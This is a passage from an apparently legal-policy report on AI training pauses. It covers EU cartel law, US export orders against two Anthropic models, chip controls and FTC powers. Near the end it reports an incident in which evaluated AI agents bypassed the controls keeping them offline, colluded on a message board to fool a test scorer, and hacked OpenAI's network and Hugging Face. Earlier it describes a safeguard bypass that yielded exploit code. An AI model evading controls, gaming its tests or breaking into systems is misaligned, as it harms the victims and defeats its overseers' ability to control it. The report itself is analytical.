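Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to fit small tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres, as the European Commission (2021) recorded in its official summary. They also reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption and exchanged sensitive information on these points, the law firm Reed Smith (2021) reports. The conduct continued until October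 2014. It allowed each company to estimate how much exhaust cleaning its rivals planned, and gave it less reason to fear that one of them would clean much more than the law required.

The Commission had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict a technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). The carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up markets. Volkswagen was fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. Its fine would have been around €727 million, according to *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning* (2021), a post on a competition law blog. All three received a 10 percent reduction for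 settling, and the law firm Kramer Levin mentions a further 20 percent reduction because the case was novel. BMW called the case "uncharted territory for antitrust law" in a statement quoted by CarExpert.

The carmakers argued that small tanks were part of a plan for convenient refilling. But they all admitted taking part in the cartel and settled, so no court tested the Commission's theory. No court ruled on the American pollution-control case of 1969 either. The Commission had also accused the carmakers of agreeing to avoid or delay particle filters in petrol cars, which would have been an even closer parallel to a pause, but it dropped that charge. The cartel was separate from the "dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

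### The cooperation that the Commission left alone

On the day of the decision, the head of DG Competition, the Commission's competition department, sent the carmakers a letter about the rest of their joint work on these systems. The letter, published under the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. It explains why, which makes it a useful guide for AI companies, although it is not a formal decision. The table covers five of the eight, with AI analogies that DG Competition has not endorsed.

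| What the carmakers did together | Why DG Competition did not object | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own cars | Shared testing software that each developer runs on its own models |
| Focused joint development on one type of cleaning system | Each could still develop and sell other types | Joint research on one safety method |
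| Wrote requirements for parts | These were minimum standards that anyone could exceed | Minimum safety standards |
| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | They shared demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form | Pooled statistics on incidents |
| Prepared a common position on future emissions laws | They sought only to influence legislation | Joint lobbying for a law on pacing |

In most of these cases each carmaker remained free to do better than the others, a freedom that companies give up when they promise not to start a training run.

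### Where the comparison with a pause holds

The car decision answers an objection AI companies might raise, that competition law covers prices and products while a pause concerns research. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong", as quoted in Sharing4Good's *Antitrust*. Engineers had created a cartel by discussing tank sizes. Safety researchers would be exchanging the same kind of information if they told one another how much computing power their next models will use and when training will start.

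The comparison is weaker when it comes to harm. The carmakers had the technology to make cleaner cars and agreed not to use it fully. Vestager complained that they had denied consumers the chance to buy less polluting cars, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). The carmakers limited a safety benefit, whereas AI companies in a pause would be trying to limit a risk. A closer AI equivalent would be an agreement on how little safety testing is enough, with each company promising not to do more.

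This difference only partly helps the AI companies, because a pause also withholds benefits. Newer models may be more useful in medicine, and some may be safer than the ones they replace. The companies would have to show that the risk they avoid outweighs what customers lose, and EU law provides specifically for that argument.

### How Article 101 works

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include limits on production, technical development and investment, and a halt to large training runs could involve all three. The article makes prohibited agreements void but exempts agreements that meet four conditions.

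The carmakers' agreement restricted competition "by object", meaning that it was harmful enough by nature that the Commission did not need to prove its effects. Good intentions do not take an agreement out of this category. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce overcapacity restricted competition by object, even though a government task force had recommended reducing capacity. Under the plan, processors that stayed in business would pay others to close. The Court sent the case back to the Irish courts to consider the exemption.

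The "by object" category resembles the American per se rule, but an agreement in this category can still qualify for exemption if it meets all four conditions. European law therefore entitles the AI companies to have their safety argument considered, whereas a US court applying the per se rule would refuse to consider it.

If they lose that argument, the pause becomes illegal and unenforceable. If the contract in Alaga and Schuett's contractual version violated Article 101, a court in the EU could not enforce its penalties, so a company could resume training without facing them.

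### The four conditions applied to the six-month halt

The four companies in the running example have to prove that they meet each condition.

The companies must first show that the halt improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Commission accepted a similar argument in 1999, after makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. It exempted the agreement because the energy savings far outweighed the extra cost of the machines. No one can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe as confidently as those savings, so the companies would do better to point to specific flaws, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in, and show how they would use the six months to repair them.

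Consumers must also receive a fair share of the benefit. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow companies to count benefits to society at large if the customers harmed by the agreement belong substantially to the group that benefits. This is probably the easiest condition for the AI companies to meet, because a subscriber who waits six months for a better model is as exposed to a major cyberattack as anybody else.

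The third condition, that the restriction be indispensable, is the hardest to meet. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra alone, and Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run alone, so the Commission could ask why they need an agreement. They could answer that a company can stop for two weeks but not for six months while its rivals keep going. Even then, a pause limited to models with a known dangerous flaw would be less restrictive and might achieve most of the benefit. The companies would also have to explain why existing law is not enough. Levante-EMV's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said the EU already asks developers for information about their safety structures and use of outside experts.

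Finally, the agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The four would still compete on price and service with their existing models, and they could resume training after six months. The fifth developer's continued training makes this condition easier to meet, because a strong rival would still be improving its models, but it weakens the case on the first condition, because the halt would remove less of the danger.

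The halt as drafted would probably not meet the indispensability requirement. Alaga and Schuett's original scheme, in which a failed test triggers the pause and a repair ends it, is much more likely to meet it.

The companies cannot apply for an exemption because the EU abolished that procedure in 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements and defend them if challenged. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on novel questions. In April 2020 the Commission gave makers of generic medicines a "comfort letter" so that they could coordinate supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. Such letters do not bind national courts.

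### What Hua and Belfield found

The main academic study of these questions is *AI & Antitrust* (2021), published in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology by Hua, a competition lawyer, and Belfield, an AI governance researcher. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies and concluded that these should not raise serious competition concerns if carefully structured.

Most of the fourteen are ways of building trust, such as exchanging information, monitoring one another and setting standards. Two are for the longer term. One is a "windfall clause", in which a company promises to share extreme profits from AI widely. The other is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with certain rival projects and assist them. This is the closest of the fourteen to a pause, and Hua and Belfield acknowledge that it could require a company to effectively shut down. They think the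 extreme risks of advanced AI can justify such sacrifices.

Their optimism needs two qualifications. The article set out to find lawful ways to cooperate and assumed that cooperation should succeed. It also appeared in spring 2021, a few months before the Commission fined the carmakers for limiting technical development. They did warn that legal uncertainty might discourage companies from cooperating even if no authority ever investigated them.

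### Why permission from Washington would not count elsewhere

Competition authorities claim power over foreign companies whose conduct affects their domestic markets. Hua and Belfield explain that EU competition law can apply to any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU, with fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

The leading case is *Wood Pulp* (1988), in which the Commission had fined pulp producers from outside the European Community for coordinating the prices they charged European customers. The Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had jurisdiction because the producers had put their agreement into practice in Europe, wherever they had made it. In *Intel* (2017), the Court confirmed that the Commission can also have jurisdiction over conduct that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. A pause agreed in San Francisco would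 delay new models for European customers as much as for American ones.

*Wood Pulp* also addressed whether a US antitrust exemption protects companies in Europe. Some of the American producers belonged to an export association that a 1918 statute exempted from US antitrust law, and they argued that Europe should respect the exemption. The Court saw no conflict between the two legal systems, because the American statute allowed the association to coordinate but did not require it to.

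Amodei asked for this kind of permission. He wanted the US government to mediate "or at least enable" cooperation between the companies, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A business review letter, a Section 708 agreement or an exemption from Congress would leave the companies free not to pause, so none would protect them from EU competition law. A US law that ordered them to stop training would be different, because they would no longer be choosing to restrict competition.

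American courts have made a similar distinction. Chinese vitamin C makers were sued in New York for fixing export prices and argued that Chinese law had required it. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted this and dismissed the case out of respect for China's laws. The Chinese company in the example would therefore be safer in the United States if Beijing ordered it to pause than if Beijing only approved the pause.

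The Commission can also act before it finishes an investigation. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while an antitrust case continued, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. The Commission had opened the case the previous December, so its emergency procedure took about as long as the halt in the example. It could still fine the companies after the halt ended.

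The United Kingdom has had a separate system since it left the EU. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a prohibition modelled on Article 101, with the same four conditions for exemption. It covers foreign agreements that have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on UK trade. In April 2025 the CMA and the Commission separately fined carmakers on the same day for the same collusion over recycling old vehicles. The two sides signed a cooperation agreement in early 2026, but each still decides its own cases.

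Unlike Article 101, British law allows a minister to exclude an agreement from its ban on anticompetitive agreements for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", as ministers did for supermarkets during the pandemic. The CMA has also taken a generous view of climate agreements since 2023, counting benefits to all UK consumers and not only to buyers of the product. It could do the same for AI safety agreements, though a minister or a court could still disagree.

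In China, the State Administration for Market Regulation enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law, which covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market. The law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology. It allows exemptions for technical progress and for public interests such as disaster relief, usually only if consumers benefit and competition survives. A pause among US companies alone might have little effect in China, where their chatbots are largely unavailable. If a Chinese developer joined, the agreement would clearly fall under the regulator's jurisdiction. The regulator answers to the Chinese government, whose newspapers have attacked the slowdown proposal.

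Other countries could act too. Canada makes it a crime for competitors to agree to restrict production or supply, with prison terms of up to 14 years (Vernier, 2026, *Ralentir l'IA par sécurité, ou s'entendre entre concurrents?*).

### What the authorities said in 2026

Three senior members of the European Commission spoke about AI within five days of Amodei's essay and disagreed. On 15 September Virkkunen said it was not very realistic to expect an agreement to slow down, because someone would always want to accelerate. She preferred an international agreement on safety rules.

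The next day, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU would arrange a discussion with the major AI companies about how public authorities could support their efforts "to pace the frontier". She said that if the people building the technology thought it was time to slow down, Europe should think so too. She gave no date and named no companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*).

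Teresa Ribera, the EU competition commissioner, spoke in New York on 17 September, and Law360 ran the headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. That reported view contradicts the premise of Amodei's essay, that competition makes AI more dangerous. Perlman (2026) reports that a senior US official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. In an extract published in the European Commission's *Newsroom*, Ribera said that a key aim of her enforcement was to stop large technology companies from extending their old dominance into AI. *EU competition chief promises 'sharp' antitrust enforcement with new guidelines* (Hirst, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier she had said EU rules would apply equally to all companies, wherever they came from.

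None of these remarks is a legal ruling on a pause. Von der Leyen's offer is the most encouraging for the companies, but Ribera's department would investigate any agreement they reached. It is unclear whether the CMA or the Chinese regulator has taken a public position.

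## The June 2026 export control order against two Anthropic models

Competition authorities can forbid companies to pause together, but they cannot order a company to stop. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department came close to giving such an order. After a single letter from the department, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models worldwide, three days after releasing them. The department used export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries, because it had no AI statute to rely on.

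### From launch to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the administration heard of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

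At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published in The Straits Times. Until further notice, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

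Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the restriction also covered the company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The permission also covered the foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Mythos 5 came back first despite its weaker safeguards, presumably because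 the government could vet its users one by one.

Lutnick withdrew the controls by letter on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Reuters also saw this letter, and The Jerusalem Post published its account as *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases.

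The published accounts mention no penalty for breaking these undertakings. The department hardly needed one, since it could always send another letter.

### The reasons, as far as anyone outside knows them

In a brief public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to Amazon's bypass, but says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass.

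*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company. At least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work says it was defensive research, not a bypass.

Anthropic objected that the order withheld almost nothing from attackers. It repeated the tests on other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also said it wanted the government to be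 able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

According to Hoefer, the two sides disagreed about whether a government should restrict a model only when it adds to what adversaries can already do, or whenever it has a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic argued for the narrower test. There is a serious argument for the broader test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model would fail it, and Anthropic warned that applying the June standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

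That would amount to a pause in deployment, imposed through export licensing. Alaga and Schuett did not specify how dangerous an ability must be to justify stopping a model. In June the Commerce Department decided this for one company but published no standard that others could follow.

### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power to control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and decides on licences. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

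The regulations apply to goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something. The table lists four kinds of movement that can require a licence. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) defines the first three, and the law firm Steptoe explains the fourth. The examples assume, as the department did in June, that access to a model is a transfer of the model.

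| Term | Meaning | Example with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Export | An item leaves the United States | A customer in Toronto uses the model |
| Reexport | An item goes from one foreign country to another | The customer gives its office in Brazil access |
| In-country transfer | The user or the use changes within one foreign country | A French hospital passes its account to a French software company |
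| Deemed export | A foreign person inside the United States receives controlled technology or source code | A Canadian engineer uses the model at Anthropic's office in San Francisco |

In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It expressly allows the department to do this by informing a person that a licence is required. But the section applies to technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Commerce asked for comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, but it is very unlikely to have completed the process for a model that had been on sale for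 three days.

Section 744.22(b) of the regulations is narrower and lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some basis, but knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person. The department could reply that a ban limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence service could hide its identity and location when signing up.

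### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Customers who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, but they never receive the model. Its weights, the numbers produced by training that make it work, stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud providers. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated this kind of remote use of software as not an export, provided the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote.

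Congress has also considered a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had lobbied for the bill. That lobbying gives the bill more weight than other unpassed bills, which are usually weak evidence of what an older law means.

The department's best argument is that Fable's answers can be exports. If Fable writes working attack code for somebody in another country, information that might need a licence has crossed a border. But this would make only particular answers exports, and most of Fable's answers concern ordinary programming or homework. The department would have to argue that licensing access is the only practical way to control dangerous answers, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will be dangerous. That would be a reasonable argument for passing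 a new law, but it relies on a strained reading of the existing one.

### How a company could challenge the order

A court challenge to the order could fail even if the challenger is probably right about the statute, because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies normally use that law to challenge federal agencies, and it lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary or misreads the law.

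A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution, or that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning plainly outside its powers. For the second claim, the company must show that the department broke a clear command in the statute, not just that the company's reading of the statute is better. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. A Chinese textile maker made such a claim in 2022 after the department put it on a trade blacklist, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it.

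Anthropic's most promising argument would have been procedural. If section 4817 requires public comment before the government identifies a technology, skipping that step looks more like disobeying the statute than interpreting it in a debatable way. The company could also have argued that the order violated the First Amendment. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects access to an AI model's answers.

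One Anthropic customer did go to court. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the order exceeded the authority granted by the 2018 Act. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to cancel. It is unclear whether a judge ruled on the case.

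Anthropic negotiated, though it could also have applied for a licence or appealed to a more senior official in the same department. The talks restored its products in 18 days, and few lawsuits move that fast. The department's theory therefore remains untested, and officials can use it again.

### What the power could do to a pause

The June order stopped people from using two models but did not restrict training. Anthropic's American staff could keep using Fable and Mythos internally, including to build their successors. An identical order to OpenAI in July would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside OpenAI.

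Anthropic shut the models down worldwide partly because it could not verify users' citizenship. If it had been able to, it could have kept serving Americans. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. As those controls improve, a similar order will disrupt the American market less.

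The rule on foreign employees is more likely to affect development. If the letter had arrived while the model was still in training, foreign researchers would have needed licences to work with its source code and unpublished technical details. This use of the power does not depend on the weak theory about remote access, because the deemed export rule has long covered source code and technology. Chip and aerospace companies routinely apply for such licences for their engineers. A laboratory that depended heavily on foreign researchers might have to reorganise its teams or suspend some projects.

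Such an order could not stop training altogether. US citizens could continue, as could permanent residents, whom the regulations do not count as foreign persons. So could AI agents, which have no nationality and do a growing share of the work. The department would also have to justify the order by the risk that know-how would leak abroad, even though its real aim was to slow the laboratory. With so little court review, a company might struggle to expose this. But Lutnick's decision to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June suggests that he did not want to hold back the company's research.

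Export law would also limit what the companies in a pause could tell one another. During the six-month halt, the three US companies may want to send technical test results to the Chinese one. The regulations do not cover published information, so the companies could share any results they publish. Sending unpublished technology to China is an export, even by email, and whether it needs a licence depends on the content. A statement that a model passed or failed a test is unlikely to need one, but instructions for reproducing a cyberattack might.

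### Why a letter to one company is not a rule for all

An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. For 18 days, Anthropic could not sell its best models anywhere, while its rivals could still sell theirs abroad. The order therefore did not create the shared conditions that a coordinated pause needs.

The department could have sent similar letters to every US frontier developer on the same day. Obeying such orders would raise no antitrust problem. But the orders would cover access by foreigners, so an agreement to stop training would still need its own legal protection.

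Letters can also lead to a general rule. In August 2022 the department used them to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and that October it issued industry-wide rules. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do something similar for models by publishing technical criteria under a temporary classification for newly controlled items. BIS used that classification in 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images.

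In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule applied to every developer and listed the allied countries that could expect approval. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The repeal came five months after the department treated access to Fable as an export, and it removed the department's only published control on frontier models as such.

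Other developers nevertheless took notice of the June letter. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". An executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary testing, and the letter to Anthropic gave companies more reason to take part.

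### Control through chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips. Nearly all of the best ones, even those made in Taiwan, depend on US designs, software or manufacturing equipment. The US claims legal control over many of these chips wherever they are, so Commerce can influence training in countries where it could not give developers orders.

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of these chips to China. In October 2023, BIS extended the restriction to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Chinese developers responded by renting computing power over the internet from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became leading importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

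A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier or data centre operator needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, or equipment, software or technology that goes with it.
2. The company exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
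3. The company knows that the item is for a data centre that provides computing power to restricted customers, or is aware of a high probability of this.
4. Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China.
5. The computing power exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

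Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, scores about 15,800 on that measure, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the amount of training compute at which the old control on model weights began to apply. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train a frontier model in any useful time. Its threshold is also based on hardware speed rather than training compute, which sets the limit in the six-month halt.

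Splitting a contract among several sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites share work as a single system. Hiring an intermediary does not avoid it either. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers computing power used to train a model for a restricted company. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are, and a refusal to answer counts against the sale.

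The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia switches its chips from local customers to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. Operators that were already serving such customers on a large scale need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS decides case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

The new rule's legal basis is also disputed. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act authorises every part of the rule. Even so, the department is in a stronger position than it was with Fable, because it is regulating what happens to physical chips after they leave the United States or a factory that uses US technology. A foreign operator that ignores the rule also risks losing its supply of new chips, whatever its own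 government thinks of US jurisdiction.

### The reported effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, a Beijing developer, rents much of its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It expects the gap between major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access, according to a person who knows its operations, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The same person thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

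This is a forecast from an unnamed source, made within days of the rule taking effect, and it assumes a complete cut-off. Moonshot has been trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already late with its GLM-5.5 model, partly because US companies had become better at preventing distillation (training one model on another's answers).

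If the forecast is right, the chip rule will delay a frontier developer by about as long as the halt in the example, without the developer's consent. No other US power described so far could do that to a company training in secret abroad. But the delay would affect only developers that depend on chips the US can restrict. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects Moonshot and Alibaba to suffer more than companies that train partly on Chinese hardware.

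### Slowing a rival is not pausing together

A mutual pause binds each side because it also binds the others, but the November rule imposes no requirements on American developers. BIS presents it as a way to keep computing power from threatening US national security. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with US headquarters that meet reporting conditions. White House officials were trying to win the AI race when they earlier accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips improperly and stealing from Fable to build Kimi K3, an accusation reported in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*.

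Chip controls could still make an American pause easier, because they weaken Mike Johnson's objection about China. If Chinese developers fall another six months behind, US companies could stop for six months and keep their current lead. But the rule doesn't require them to stop, and they could use the time to get further ahead instead. The Chinese government would also have little reason to join a pause that preserved a US lead the controls had helped create.

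The department could use the power as an incentive by granting chip licences only to developers that keep to a pause. It has already loosened controls once, in January 2026, when it began to consider some direct chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Conditional licences would give Chinese developers something to gain from a pause, and counting chips might help to verify it.

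If the fifth company in the example is American and trains its models in the United States, the department cannot use export law to cut off its hardware, because buying chips in Texas for a data centre in Texas is not an export.

The leverage over China may not last either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and US models to widen in the near term, but that the move to domestic chips could later make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei's processors. Triolo calls 2027 the critical year for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, Washington will have less to offer in return for a pause.

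## The July 2026 OpenAI incident, consumer protection and state law

Federal and state officials responded to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with much older laws on unfair business practices, misleading claims and public nuisance, rather than export controls, which were of little use. In September, Sam Altman still described the break-in as the most serious misbehaviour OpenAI had seen.

### What happened, and what OpenAI paused

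While OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, agents running on those models bypassed the controls meant to keep them offline. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert led to the discovery on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

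For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator, and one, Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, a safety group. Greenblatt (2026) published a summary under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. Of these, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

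The investigators took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour. They did not assess how good the safeguards were or how far the security breach went, and a court would want to know both.

OpenAI then paused some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

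On 20 September another model gained limited internet access during a training exercise. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and operation with tools for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

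Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

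### What the FTC can do about an unsafe developer

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition law, under which it could sue over a pause, and is also the main federal consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every industry, with separate legal tests for unfairness and deception.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Two of OpenAI's statements look vulnerable to a deception claim. The first is its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities require which safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted experts who thought the July models might have reached the level at which the policy required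 OpenAI to halt development. The second is an August statement that staff were expected to pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. In September the automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI could reply that it had described a goal and given no guarantee or, probably better, that hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for the way its maker monitors research. Deception law also has an awkward side effect, because a company that never promises to pause cannot be sued for breaking such a promise.

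A practice can be unfair regardless of what the company said, if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefit to consumers or competition. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this test against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details. The victims need not be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), another appeals court held a company liable for running a cheque-printing website that fraudsters used to draw on strangers' bank accounts. The FTC could therefore count harm to Hugging Face's users, though it would have to show that the harm was substantial.

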